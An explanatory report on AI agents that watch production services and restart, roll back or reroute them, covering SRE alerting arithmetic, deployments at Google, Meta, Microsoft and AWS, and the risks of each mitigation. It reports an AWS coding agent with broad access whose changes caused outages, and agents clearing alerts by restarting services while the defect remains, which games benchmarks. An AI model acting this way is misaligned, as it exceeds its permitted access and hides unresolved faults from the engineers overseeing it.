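# AI agents that monitor production services and restart or roll them back

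## What are observers and remediation agents?

Companies that run software for other people have to monitor it day and night and repair it when it fails. Some now use AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses what to do next, for part of this work. An *observer* is an agent that reads data about running software and reports problems, but changes nothing. A *remediation agent* can also change the software or the machines it runs on to end a failure, for example by restarting a program, restoring an earlier version (a *rollback*) or adding capacity. Both kinds can run on the same language model and read the same data, but a remediation agent can do more harm by mistake. It can take down a service that was still working or destroy data, whereas an observer's mistakes waste an engineer's time or send the engineer after the wrong cause.

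### Production, alerts and incidents

A *production* service is a live system that real users depend on, as opposed to a test system. One example is the part of an online shop that takes payments. A production service usually runs as several identical copies, or *replicas*, on different machines. A load balancer spreads incoming requests among them, so one replica can crash without many customers noticing. The service also depends on other services, such as a database, and its engineers keep changing it with new releases and configuration.

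A running system emits data about itself, called *telemetry*. Metrics are numbers over time, such as memory use or errors per minute. Logs record single events, and a trace records one request's path through every service that handled it. Monitoring software compares the metrics with rules and sends an *alert* if, for example, the error rate stays above a threshold for several minutes. A serious alert pages the *on-call engineer*, the person whose turn it is to respond at any hour. That engineer may have a *runbook*, written instructions for a known kind of failure. A failure bad enough to need an organised response is called an *incident*.

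Site reliability engineering (SRE) developed around this work at Google more than twenty years ago. Its practitioners set a target for each service, called a *service level objective*, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the *error budget*, the amount of failure the target allows. With even traffic, a total outage uses up that budget in about 43 minutes, which is why people in this field care so much about saving five or ten minutes.

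Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers in a major outage to make the system work as well as it can before looking for the cause, for instance by sending traffic away from a broken group of machines. The chapter compares this to the training of pilots, who learn to fly the airplane first and troubleshoot second. An action that stops the harm to users is a *mitigation*, whether or not anybody yet knows the *root cause*, the defect or event that started the failure. If a new release breaks the payment service, a rollback lets customers pay again before engineers have found the bug.

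O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* argues that teams can save time by building a few mitigations that work on many different faults. It says this is far easier than helping people understand unfamiliar faults much faster, which nobody knows how to do. A team can use these mitigations, which include restarts and rollbacks, before it understands the problem. A restart erases any evidence the program held in memory, so Google's engineers advise saving logs and other traces of the failure even in a hurry. When a bug is corrupting data beyond recovery, they would rather freeze the system than keep the service up.

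### Automation before language models

Software has long restarted other software without AI. The standard example is Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines. An engineer declares a desired state, such as three replicas of the payment service. Small programs inside Kubernetes, called controllers, repeatedly compare that declaration with the current state and request changes that bring the two closer. If one replica dies, a controller detects that only two remain and requests another. The Kubernetes document *Controllers* compares this process to a thermostat, which continually switches the heating on or off to keep a room at the set temperature.

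A program that has exited is easy to detect, but a program can also hang, which means it keeps running without making progress. Kubernetes detects hangs with a health check called the *liveness probe*. By default, it tests the program every ten seconds and restarts it after three failures in a row, so a hung program is working again within about half a minute plus its start-up time. A separate check, the *readiness probe*, withholds traffic from a replica that cannot serve it yet but does not restart it.

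These mechanisms act quickly and use few resources, but they can still do damage. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* warns that a badly designed liveness probe can cause a cascading failure. Under heavy load, a healthy replica answers slowly and fails the probe. Kubernetes restarts it, the remaining replicas take over its share of the load, and they begin to fail the probe too. This happens because Kubernetes restarts any replica that fails the probe, whether it is stuck or only busy. A restart also doesn't fix faults in the application's code, which Kubernetes' developers say people must deal with separately.

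### How an agent works

In all of these cases, a person decided the response in advance. Birol Yildiz, whose company builds an agent for on-call work, uses that to distinguish workflows from agents in SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026). He calls a program that checks his email every hour and drafts replies a workflow, and defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop and chooses its own path to a solution. Swapnil Haria, a Google software engineer, similarly says of agents that "there is no script anymore" in Google's podcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*.

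A language model only produces text, and its training data ends at a fixed date, so it has no access to current facts such as how much memory a server is using. An ordinary program around the model, called the *harness*, runs functions for it, called *tools*. One tool might return a service's error rate, and another its recent releases. The harness sends the model the alert, some instructions and a list of tools. The model requests a tool and supplies its inputs. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which then requests another tool or gives its answer. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or time.

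The agent uses each result to decide what to check next. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu describes an alarm on a new model at the team that runs the servers behind Kiro, the AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services. The alarm looked like a general shortage of capacity. The team's agent matched every error to the record of where the system had sent that request, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two isolated groups of servers, a pattern that a general shortage would be unlikely to produce. The agent then tested whether the groups had uneven quotas, which led it to a hidden bug in another system the service depended on. Somarouthu concedes that an engineer could have done the same, though not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts. The text grows with every step of an investigation, and the first reason long investigations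 fail is that a model can take in only so much of it.

### Read tools and write tools

An observer is an agent that can read information about a production service but cannot change the service. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, it could run `az webapp list`, which lists the existing web applications without affecting users. It may also comment on a ticket or post in a chat channel, since neither alters the service. A remediation agent also has tools that change the service, such as `az webapp restart`, which stops a live application and starts it again, and credentials that production will accept (*write access*). The same model in the same loop can be either kind of agent, depending on its tools and credentials. Instructing a remediation agent not to restart anything does not remove its ability to do so.

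Ramón Medrano Llamas, a reliability engineer who appears with Haria in the Google episode, says write tools call for caution because it is hard to predict how and when a model will call them. A coding agent works in a sandbox, where the worst outcome is a program that fails its tests. An agent in production has no such protection, and he says that if it decides to move traffic away from every data centre at once, it will do so.

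### One incident from alert to check

Microsoft sells an agent for Azure and explains it with a hypothetical night-time incident. The example covers every stage of the loop.

At 3:47 AM an alert fires for high memory use on a service named prod-api. The agent acknowledges the alert in PagerDuty, the system that pages engineers, and starts to investigate with read-only tools. It finds that memory use has climbed to 94% since around 1:30 and that there was no recent release. Its notes on past incidents include a similar case from 15 January 2026, which a restart resolved. Based on this evidence, the agent proposes restarting the service and posts the proposal and evidence with two buttons, Approve and Deny. Nothing in production has changed yet. After someone presses Approve, the agent restarts the service, checks memory use again, finds it at 42%, and reports the incident as resolved.

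The second finding matters more than it seems to. If a release had gone out at 1:15, the same memory curve would have pointed to a rollback, because a restart would only have started the faulty version again. If traffic had doubled since midnight, the natural answer would have been to add capacity. Microsoft argues for agents over scripts because one symptom can call for different actions, and an agent chooses between them according to the evidence. Yet in the example as Microsoft gives it, a one-line rule that restarts the service at 90% memory would have worked just as well and acted sooner.

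The word "resolved" is also questionable, because nearly any program uses less memory just after a restart. A steady climb in memory use with no new release suggests a *memory leak*, a bug that makes a program keep claiming memory without releasing it, and the incident in January suggests that the bug has been there for months. The restart is a sound mitigation, but it does not fix the root cause, and a reading taken a minute later cannot show whether the climb has begun again. Microsoft also presents this as something the agent handles "while you sleep", but in the mode it describes, somebody must be awake to approve the restart.

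### What the language model adds and what it costs

An agent can therefore consider context when choosing an action, including plain-language context such as old incident notes, but it is less predictable. An engineer can read a liveness probe's settings and know what it will do in every case. Haria remarks that one can work out a fixed algorithm's result with pen and paper, but cannot check an agent's path from input to output that way. The same alert on two nights may lead to different investigations and perhaps different actions.

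Google engineers Malesevic and Heiser write in *AI in SRE*, a May 2026 post, that AI-based systems are powerful and "not always deterministic", and they hold as a principle that automation which already works can stay. On that view, agents should handle the incidents that fixed rules can't, which are generally the ones that wake people up. A liveness probe would probably have missed the memory problem at 3:47, since a program at 94% memory can still answer its health check.

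### Agents in use in 2026

Operators' reports from 2026 describe agents working on real incidents with quite different amounts of authority. The Kiro team's agent is an observer. Somarouthu reported in August that it completes about 250 investigations a month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes, and that 96.9% of its tool calls are reads. Its access to the production accounts is read-only by default. It posts its diagnosis on the ticket, and a person decides what to do. The team forbids it to close tickets or change their severity. It increasingly drafts code for repairs, but a person must review that code before it is used.

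Mitra (2026), in *Teaching AI to Fight Fires*, describes an agent at Meta that had investigated more than 1,000 incidents by June. During one incident, early on a Saturday, errors rose on a recommendation service. The agent queried several data sources at once and found a configuration change at 01:17, a jump in errors at 01:22 and no new code. It proposed rolling back that one change, naming the exact setting and its previous value, and the on-call engineer approved. The timing made the change a good lead but did not prove that it caused the errors. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, told a London conference the same year that models are superb at reading logs but still struggle to separate causation from correlation (Palcuie, 2026, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*). At Meta, the engineer makes that judgement. Mitra says most of the agent's value still lies in investigation, and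 the company is only beginning to let it carry out low-risk, reversible actions itself, in business hours and under supervision.

*AI in SRE*, a white paper from May by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that Google runs both kinds of agent side by side. AI Alert only observes. It intercepts an alert, spends about two minutes gathering recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents, and attaches these to the alert with links to the data. AI Operator needs a person to approve its proposals for critical operations, but it mitigates minor incidents on its own. After a mitigation, it waits for a set period and stops if the alert clears. Otherwise, it investigates again and looks for another mitigation, and it hands over to a person when it cannot find the cause. This check allows more time than the single memory reading in Microsoft's illustration. AI Operator has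 run on thousands of incidents, though the white paper doesn't report in how many it acted without approval.

Vendors report that agents have similar authority outside the largest companies. Cognition announced an on-call version of its agent, Devin, in October. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Devin Oncall*, write that it handles thousands of production alerts a day. They add that it often remedies medium-severity problems at one customer, Reducto, before paging an engineer, and that it has dealt with half of all incidents at another, AngelList, from start to finish on its own.

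## How does an observer tell that a service is unhealthy?

Agents such as Google's AI Operator start work when an alert arrives. By then a simpler program has classified the service as unhealthy, usually by comparing a measurement with a limit. The choice of measurement and limit determines which failures the monitoring misses and how often it raises false alarms.

### What a probe can detect

The simplest check sends the program a request and waits for an answer. A Kubernetes liveness probe can request a web page, open a network connection or run a command inside the program's container, the closed environment it runs in. By default it waits one second for a response. If it requests a web page, Kubernetes checks only the status code, the number in the reply that signals success or failure. A payment service with a working health page would pass this probe while rejecting every card. A probe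 that only opens a connection is weaker, because the program passes even if it closes the connection at once.

Engineers can make a probe stricter by having it test the database and other services that the program needs. Kubernetes' documentation puts that test in the readiness probe, which only withholds traffic when it fails, and describes a liveness probe that checks the application alone. If the liveness probes tested the database too, a database failure would make Kubernetes restart every replica of a healthy program.

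### Burn rates

A probe tests one replica with an artificial request. Engineers measure how well the service is working for customers by calculating the share of real requests that fail. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains why it works badly to alert whenever the error rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1%, the obvious rule for a service with a 99.9% target. Ten minutes at that rate use only 0.02% of the month's error budget, so the rule could raise 144 alerts a day, every day, while the service met its target.

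Many monitoring systems can be set to alert only if the error rate stays high for several minutes. This delays the alert as long for a total outage as for a slight problem, and a single good reading restarts the wait. In Google's example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, and the rule requires ten consecutive bad minutes. The alert never fires, even though each failure uses almost 12% of the month's error budget.

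Google recommends alerting on the *burn rate* instead, which is the error rate divided by the error rate that the target permits. A burn rate of 1 uses up the budget, which is 43.2 minutes of total failure for a 99.9% target, in exactly 30 days. At a burn rate of 14.4, 1.44% of requests fail. An hour is 1/720 of 30 days, so an hour at this rate uses 14.4/720 of the budget, or 2%, and the whole budget would last 50 hours. Google suggests three starting points for a 99.9% target:

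| Budget used | Period | Burn rate | Error rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | page an engineer |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | page an engineer |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 0.1% | open a ticket |

With steady traffic, the first rule detects a total outage after 52 seconds, when the average error rate over the past hour passes 1.44%. But that average stays high for almost an hour after the service recovers, so Google also requires the error rate over the last five minutes to exceed 1.44%. The alert then clears about five minutes after the errors stop. An agent like AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears after a mitigation, so with only the one-hour average, it could conclude that a successful rollback had failed and try something else.

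Burn rates work less well for services with little traffic. If a service receives ten requests an hour and one fails, the hourly error rate is 10%, or 100 times the permitted rate (Google's chapter prints 1,000, which does not fit its other figures). That one failure uses 13.9% of the month's error budget and triggers a page. A team can add artificial requests to steady the error rate, but their successes will hide a fault that affects only real customers.

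The method fails for a different reason when the target is very strict. A total outage uses up the monthly error budget of a 99.999% service in 26 seconds, and many monitoring systems take longer than that to collect their next reading.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a check runs once a minute and wrongly reports a healthy service as failing one time in a thousand. In 30 days it runs 43,200 times and raises about 43 false alarms. If the service has five real incidents that month and the check catches them all, the team receives about 48 alarms. Google calls the share of alarms that are significant *precision*, and the share of significant events that raise an alarm *recall*. This check has perfect recall but only about 10% precision, because healthy minutes far outnumber failing ones. For half the alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 8,600.

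Suppose that every alarm triggers a restart. The service then restarts 48 times a month, and 43 of those restarts are unnecessary. If it runs as a single copy that takes a minute to start, the unnecessary restarts cause 43 minutes of downtime, which is the entire monthly error budget of a 99.9% service before counting any real failures. With three replicas, each restart removes only a third of the capacity, and customers may not notice at a quiet hour.

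Kubernetes' default of waiting for three failures in a row is meant to prevent false alarms. Errors are often correlated, though, so three false failures in a row are more likely than the one in a billion you would get from independent errors at a rate of one in a thousand. An overloaded replica is probably still slow when the next probe arrives, so the rule filters out brief glitches but not the overload that can start a cascading failure.

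If the alarms go to a person instead, each one takes 15 to 20 minutes for a first look, according to an engineering team's account published by CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. At that rate, 43 false alarms a month take up 11 to 14 hours for one service. False alarms also make real ones easier to miss. *AlertGuardian* (2026) traces many alerts at a large internet company with hundreds of millions of users to thresholds so low that normal fluctuations crossed them, and warns that engineers overlook important alerts when there are so many.

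### Unusual readings and unhappy users

Traffic that is normal on a Monday morning would be strange on a Sunday night, but a fixed threshold is the same at both times. *Statistical anomaly detection* instead estimates the usual range from past data. A simple version compares each reading with readings from the same hour in earlier weeks and flags it if it is more than three standard deviations from their average. Even if nothing is wrong and the readings follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of them will be flagged, which is about 117 a month for a single metric read once a minute.

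Better statistics can reduce that number, but an unusual reading may still be harmless. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that a feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic can look like a failure, because the metrics don't show what users were trying to do. Google therefore also uses anomaly detection once an incident is under way. Its Investigation Dashboards flag unusual readings, check whether they coincide with the alert, and estimate whether they are worth investigating and whether one of them is the cause. Machine-learning detection raised the number of findings by 195%, though that figure doesn't show how many were useful. Google also credits the dashboards with cutting the average time to mitigation by about 44% in the incidents they support.

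Some failures don't change the metrics. If a shop displays prices in the wrong currency, every request still succeeds, so the error rate stays flat, but customers complain. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines monitoring as work on quantitative data, which would exclude those complaints. Detectr, a newer Google system, uses Gemini language models to detect outages from customer complaints.

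Detectr collects posts from social media, support requests and product forums. It discards irrelevant ones, groups similar reports that may describe the same outage, removes groups that look like noise, and writes a structured report for the responsible team. The number of complaints gives a rough measure of severity, and some trivial problems never appear because users don't bother to report them. Teams in Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search use the system, and they learned of many outages mainly through it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues estimate that it has reduced the impact on customers by hundreds of hours in total. It works best as a supplement to metrics, since it can detect a failure only after enough users have been affected and written about it.

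### Gathering context after an alert

Most agents that observe production leave detection to these older methods and try to explain the resulting alerts. The team in the CNCF account uses HolmesGPT, an open-source agent that posts its initial findings in the same chat thread as the alert. If a program restarts, the agent might read its exit code (the number a program returns when it stops), fetch its logs, and then check whether the processor was overloaded. The order depends on what the agent finds and what data exist. Some of the team's services have central logs and traces, while others have only basic metrics and whatever Kubernetes can report.

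Google's AI Alert investigates an alert before it reaches a person. This delays the response, so the system has a limit of about two minutes and runs its queries in parallel to finish in time. In a total outage, two minutes use nearly 5% of the monthly error budget of a 99.9% service, but at a burn rate of 14.4 they use less than 0.1%. The system links its findings to the data because its designers want facts that an engineer can verify rather than speculation, though it may still suggest possible root causes.

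A companion feature, Incident Hypothesis, offers the engineer one credible lead and steps for checking it. Google compared incidents with and without the feature in an A/B test and found that it shortened the average time to mitigation by 10%. The 44% gain for the dashboards is larger but has weaker evidence, since the white paper describes no comparison group for it.

### The Kiro team's triage agent

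The Kiro team's agent takes longer than AI Alert and tries to diagnose the problem. Somarouthu describes one incident, in which an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because an AI model's responses were stalling partway through. Monitoring opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program that watches the ticket queue started an agent session. The agent identified the problem, measured and classified it, tested competing explanations, and posted its result 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm. Each claim on the ticket linked to the query behind it.

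The diagnosis was that responses were stalling silently, customers were affected, and the cause was either a bug in production or the way capacity was scaling. The on-call engineer then had to decide whether to escalate or have the bug fixed. The diagnosis was useful because, by Somarouthu's account, a human investigation would not have started at that hour. In a total outage, however, waiting 13 and a half minutes for a diagnosis would use almost a third of the downtime a 99.9% service is allowed in a month, so an engineer would want to try a mitigation before the diagnosis was ready.

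The team built the agent from the same command-line version of Kiro that Amazon Web Services sells, without training a special model. Engineers wrote its operating rules as plain text and connected it to logs, tickets, code reviews, chat and AWS accounts. They gave it 107 *skills*, each a written playbook for one kind of situation. The agent normally reads only an index of the skills and opens one when it matches a ticket. Putting every runbook into the instructions stopped working at about the tenth runbook, because the instructions filled up with advice on alarms that had not fired.

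The strongest available model leads each investigation and delegates routine searches to cheaper models. When the evidence is ambiguous, the system asks models from three different companies the same question and collects more evidence if they disagree. Several agents may also be looking at symptoms of the same incident, so they share a record of escalations. This lets ten agents that find the same fault in another team's system file a single ticket.

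Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's calls, and its read-only credentials for the AWS accounts prevent the remaining calls from including a restart. Without that restriction, the high share of reads would mean little. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that changes made by Amazon's Kiro coding agent, which had broader access and minimal oversight, triggered outages affecting AWS Cost Explorer.

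The triage agent also learns from its work, which creates a risk that read-only credentials do not address. When an engineer corrects it, the system stores the correction and supplies it to every future session. The agent also revises the document that misled it, drafts new playbooks for engineers to review, and draws on an archive of closed tickets. Somarouthu reports that the process for capturing lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. Because each lesson is supplied to every session, a bad entry can mislead unrelated investigations. An outdated line in one document likewise spread into several tickets.

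### Learning from old incidents at Microsoft

Microsoft has an agent for its cloud databases that learns its methods from past incidents instead of written playbooks. Language models read a year of records, covering more than 1,300 incidents, and extracted the problems engineers met and the actions they took (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026, *SuperDRI*). The result is a network of more than 10,000 points, with links that record, for example, that one problem caused another, that an action resolved a problem, or that one action usually followed another.

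When a new incident arrives, the agent finds the part of the graph that resembles it, picks a promising diagnostic query and runs it against the telemetry. It uses the result to choose the next step, and if nothing nearby fits, it searches another part of the graph. It can also repair a query that fails. The graph includes service restarts because engineers performed them in the past, but the agent's main tool runs read-only queries. All its tools run with the permissions of the engineer who requested the investigation, so its limits vary from user to user.

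Zhu and colleagues report that SuperDRI "reaches mitigation" in more than 90% of 61 incidents held out of the graph. A paper on a closely related system, by largely the same team, defines a similar measure, "mitigation reach", as the share of investigations that end with a conclusive output instead of stopping early. That output can be wrong, so SuperDRI's figure may not be a repair rate.

For a related system, *GraphMind* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a mitigation reach of 98.5% on 93 test incidents, but the results looked different in daily use. In a 12-week field study with on-call engineers, experts scored 62 conversations. The system found a definite root cause in 26%, gave useful evidence in 71% and produced nothing useful in 3%. This is a respectable result for an observer, because useful evidence shortens an engineer's search. A remediation agent that needed a definite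 cause before acting would have had one in about a quarter of the cases.

Of the weakest conversations, 45% failed because the graph did not cover the fault, often because the service was new. Another 35% failed because the telemetry had expired before anyone asked for it, and the rest failed because the agent needed data that belonged to another team.

Zhu and colleagues also found that 3.8% of GraphMind's conclusions lacked support in the queries it had run, compared with 22.7% for an agent that searched summaries of old incidents instead of a graph. When they gave the same graph and tools to GitHub Copilot, a general-purpose agent, 42% of its conclusions lacked support. Copilot tended to plan once and not revise the plan as results came in. They acknowledge that the comparison was not controlled, but it suggests that the harness has a large effect on whether an agent's conclusions rest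 on evidence.

### Correlation, cause and the reader of the report

Palcuie thinks models read logs well but can still draw wrong conclusions from real evidence. He also complains that some benchmarks present incidents as tidy problems, without the noise of a real incident at 3 a.m.

Palcuie's best example of a model reading logs well comes from New Year's Eve, when Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was returning more and more internal errors. He asked Claude to investigate, using a guide he had written on how a request travels through the system. Within seconds it found a bug in the code that processes images. It then looked at some failing requests and found that about 200 accounts were all sending exactly 22 images at a time. They belonged to a batch of about 4,000 accounts with the same email template, and the rest had never sent anything. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie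 says he himself would have filed a bug report and not called the account-abuse team.

Palcuie's example of a model mistaking the cause involves a cache. The servers that run Claude store intermediate results for text they have already processed, so that they don't have to repeat the work. If they lose the cache, they must process many prompts again, and the graphs show requests roughly doubling just as errors appear. Palcuie has corrected Claude six or seven times for reading this as a rise in demand and recommending more servers. He can add a note about this case to Claude's instructions, but he expects it to make the same mistake in other situations.

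An observer that misdiagnoses the outage as a capacity problem changes nothing itself, but an engineer who believes the diagnosis will add servers while the cache stays broken and the outage continues. Palcuie says the capacity explanation immediately sways new members of his team. Engineers who have been through the same outage know to check the cache.

Links to the data would not have exposed the mistake, because the number of requests on the graph really had doubled. Links help an engineer catch invented evidence, which is also what GraphMind's figure of 3.8% measures. To tell whether customers were sending more requests or the servers had lost their cache, the engineer needs to check the count of requests arriving from outside. That count would also have risen if customers were sending more, whereas a lost cache would mainly increase the servers' internal work. Where a rollback is easy,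 Palcuie suggests testing a suspect release more directly by rolling it back and seeing whether the errors fall, but an observer cannot do this.

A wrong explanation may also mislead later investigations. Palcuie uses Claude to draft postmortems, the written reviews that follow an outage, and finds that it settles too quickly on a single root cause when several things contributed. If nobody corrects the draft, an agent that later searches it for similar cases will start from the wrong explanation. His team now tells Claude to mark anything it is unsure of as a task for a person, and doesn't treat a postmortem as official until people have dealt with all of those tasks.

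At Google, AI Alert's findings can go straight to another agent, AI Operator, which mitigates minor incidents without approval. If AI Alert mistook a lost cache for a rise in demand, AI Operator could add capacity before anyone with experience of that failure had seen the graph.

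## When does a restart or rollback help, and when does it make things worse?

Google's engineers choose from a short, fixed list of mitigations, which includes restarting a program, rolling back a change, moving traffic away and adding capacity. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes this choice as an ideal task for a language model, which only has to match the symptoms to an item on the list. The choice matters because each action ends some failures, has no effect on others, and can make an overload worse.

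### Why a restart can work without a diagnosis

Kubernetes manages a program's replicas through a *Deployment*, an object that records which version should run and how many replicas there should be. The command `kubectl rollout restart deployment/payments` replaces every replica of a payment service. According to the Kubernetes documentation page *Deployments*, the Deployment controller makes such changes "at a controlled rate", so it replaces the replicas a few at a time.

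A restart can help even when nobody knows the cause of a failure, because the fresh replica has none of the memory, locks or network connections that the old one had accumulated. It temporarily relieves a memory leak and ends a *deadlock*, in which two parts of a program each wait for something the other holds, so neither can continue. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto et al., 2004) adds that a restart works even if the program is too broken to respond, and that it returns the software to its starting state, which is often the state its developers have tested best.

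Researchers at Stanford tested a recovery program on an auction site modelled on eBay, with 500 simulated customers. The program first restarted the single component that seemed to be failing. If that didn't help, it restarted larger parts of the site, then the whole process, and finally the operating system. It called a person if none of these restarts worked, or if the same failure kept coming back.

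The researchers injected 26 kinds of fault. By their count, restarting a small part of the application was enough for 19 of them, including deadlocks, infinite loops and memory leaks in the application. In four of those 19, the site worked again but people still had to correct wrong data by hand. A memory leak outside the application required restarting the whole process or the operating system, and no restart could repair damaged database tables.

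Restarting the whole process took 19 seconds and made an average of 3,917 requests fail. Some failed even after the process was running again, because the restart had erased customers' login sessions, which were held in memory. Restarting only the faulty component usually took about half a second and made 78 requests fail, so false alarms matter much less. A team could restart a component on 49 false alarms and one real one and lose about 3,900 requests, no more than in a single restart of the whole process.

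The same figures support acting before the diagnosis is complete. When the site's busiest component was broken, 102 requests failed in the first second of waiting, which is more than the average number that failed because of a component restart.

These results depend on the site's design. The site kept bids in a database and sessions in a separate store, so its components held no data that needed saving. A program that keeps recent data only in memory would lose that data when restarted. A companion paper, *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems*, likewise recommends rebooting on the assumption that "it is safe to try".

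### What a restart costs

How much evidence a restart destroys depends on how it is done. When Kubernetes restarts a program inside an existing replica, `kubectl logs --previous` can still retrieve the earlier log. A rollout restart replaces the replicas, and their logs are lost unless the team sends copies elsewhere. Before restarting, an engineer can keep one faulty replica for study by removing the label that ties it to the service. Kubernetes then stops sending it traffic and starts a replacement, but leaves the faulty replica running.

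A restart can also hide a defect for years. Candea and colleagues report that some of the largest US financial companies restarted their Java servers every day, mainly to recover leaked memory and other resources. This is a workable way to live with a leak if someone knows about it, but an agent that restarts a service whenever memory runs high could silence the alerts without anyone learning of the leak. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for agents that repair services, points out that repeated restarts could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems in an earlier benchmark by clearing the alert and leaving the defect in place. In the paper's own tests, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex used the command family that restarts Deployments for 29 to 40% of their changes.

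To check a restart, an engineer can run `kubectl rollout status`, which reports when the new replicas are ready, meaning only that they have started and pass their readiness probe. The error rate of real requests shows whether customers are better off. If the restart was for a memory leak, someone also has to watch memory use for about as long as the memory took to fill before.

### How many replicas can restart at once

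While a replica restarts, the others have to do its work. Ten replicas at 70% load are doing the work of seven fully busy ones. If two restart together, the remaining eight run at 87.5% load. If three restart together, the remaining seven run at 100%, and any small rise in traffic makes requests queue. If four restart together, demand exceeds the remaining capacity by about 17%.

A Kubernetes Deployment's `maxUnavailable` setting limits how many replicas a rollout may take out of service at once. The default is 25%, rounded down, so a rollout can take down two replicas out of ten. That is safe at 70% load, but at 85% the remaining eight would have to run at 106%.

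The setting only governs rollouts. If an agent deletes unhealthy replicas one by one with `kubectl delete pod`, Kubernetes replaces them but doesn't stop the agent from deleting five in a row. The setting doesn't limit restarts triggered by liveness probes either, so a badly designed probe can take down a whole service.

Small groups have the least spare capacity to cover for a restarting server. Candea and colleagues doubled the number of customers on their auction site and restarted the process on one server. In a group of two servers, 3,227 requests then took longer than eight seconds, compared with nine requests in a group of eight. Spare capacity is also usually smaller than calculated, because a new replica often starts with an empty cache and is slow until the cache fills.

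### Rolling back

A rollback also replaces the replicas, but with an older version of the program. The command is `kubectl rollout undo deployment/payments`. Kubernetes' *kubectl rollout undo* lists options for choosing a particular earlier version and for a *dry run*, which shows what the command would do without making the changes. *Kubernetes deployment rollback with kubectl rollout undo* explains that traffic moves to the older version gradually, as its replicas pass their readiness probes. If that version was healthy, the rollback takes between a few seconds and a minute.

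Running `undo` a second time brings back the broken version, because after the first rollback that is the "previous" one. The same guide is therefore wrong to call the command idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. An agent that lost the reply to its first command and tried again could restart the outage. It can avoid this by naming the version it wants.

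A rollback fixes a failure introduced by a release. It doesn't help if traffic has doubled or a database has failed, since the old version would have the same problem. In Kubernetes, a rollback also restores only what the Deployment records, mainly the program's version and some of its settings. It doesn't change the database or any configuration the team stores separately.

The database is the usual reason a rollback is unsafe. Suppose a new release of the payment service splits the column `name` into two columns and deletes the original. The old release still reads `name`, so rolling back to fix a minor bug makes all queries for customers' names fail and causes a full outage. The new release may also have saved records in a format that the old one can't read. Teams avoid this by adding the new columns in one release and deleting the old column much later, when they no longer expect to return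 to a version that needs it. Rolling updates need similar care even when nothing goes wrong, because both versions serve customers for a while. In a Kubernetes tutorial, Risko says that updating without downtime requires compatibility between the two versions.

Carlesso and Medrano Llamas give another case, writing that rolling back a program may generally be safe, but not while the service is receiving a configuration push (new settings sent to the running program). They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the older program would receive settings written for the newer one, a combination that nobody has tested. It would also be hard to tell which of the two changes caused any later rise or fall in errors. An agent therefore needs to check for database changes and other work in progress before it rolls anything back.

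A gradual rollback is a good way to check whether a release caused the problem. For a short time, both versions handle the same kind of traffic, so an engineer can compare their error rates. If the new version fails often and the old one doesn't, the release caused the problem. If both fail equally often, the cause is probably elsewhere.

### A restart that fails

Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a simulated outage at Google. Medrano Llamas is on call and gets a page. He asks Gemini CLI, a program that runs Google's Gemini model in an engineer's terminal, to investigate. The agent reads the alert, looks for metrics that moved together, searches the logs for anomalies and recommends a restart. Google's playbooks for such actions can include the command, a way to verify its effect and a way to reverse it. The plan looks solid to Medrano Llamas, and he approves it.

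The restart fails. The agent then finds that his job is the only one failing in its *cell*, a large group of machines. A fault in the machines would probably have affected other jobs too, so the problem is more likely to be in the program or its configuration. He directs the agent to the source code, and in under two minutes it finds a logic error in a recent configuration push. Both a fresh copy of the program and an older version would have read the same faulty configuration. At his request, the agent writes a change that restores the earlier configuration and adds a safeguard. He approves and submits the change, it rolls out, and the service recovers.

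The agent in this example recovers quickly from a wrong first step, which is what the example is meant to show. But the configuration had changed before the page, so the agent could have found the change before it proposed a restart. Meta's agent found the configuration change before it proposed anything. Human approval didn't prevent the mistake, because the engineer had the same evidence as the agent and found it convincing.

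### Moving traffic away

If one machine or data centre is faulty, a team can send its traffic elsewhere. For a single machine, `kubectl cordon` stops Kubernetes from placing new replicas on it, and `kubectl drain` removes the existing ones, which their Deployments replace on other machines. A team can also set a *disruption budget*, a minimum number of replicas that `kubectl drain` must leave running. To move traffic away from a whole data centre, engineers change the load balancer's settings or the DNS records, which translate a service's name into network addresses. The DNS change is slower because customers' computers store the old addresses for a time.

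Moving traffic to another location stops failures caused by a fault in the original one, such as bad hardware or a broken network link. It is also easy to reverse, and it leaves the faulty machine available for study. It doesn't help when the traffic itself causes the failure. If a certain kind of request crashes the program, moving those requests to a healthy data centre will crash the program there too.

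The new location also needs spare capacity. If a service runs in three equal data centres at 70% load and loses one, the remaining two would need to carry 105% of their capacity, so a team that wants to be able to lose one has to keep normal load below 67%. After the move, the error rate should fall, and the load on the remaining machines should settle below their limit.

Moving customers off a server while one of its components restarts can also cause more failed requests than leaving them there. Candea and colleagues found that 162 requests failed on average when they sent customers to other servers during the restart, compared with 78 when they didn't, because the rest of the affected server was still working.

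### Adding capacity

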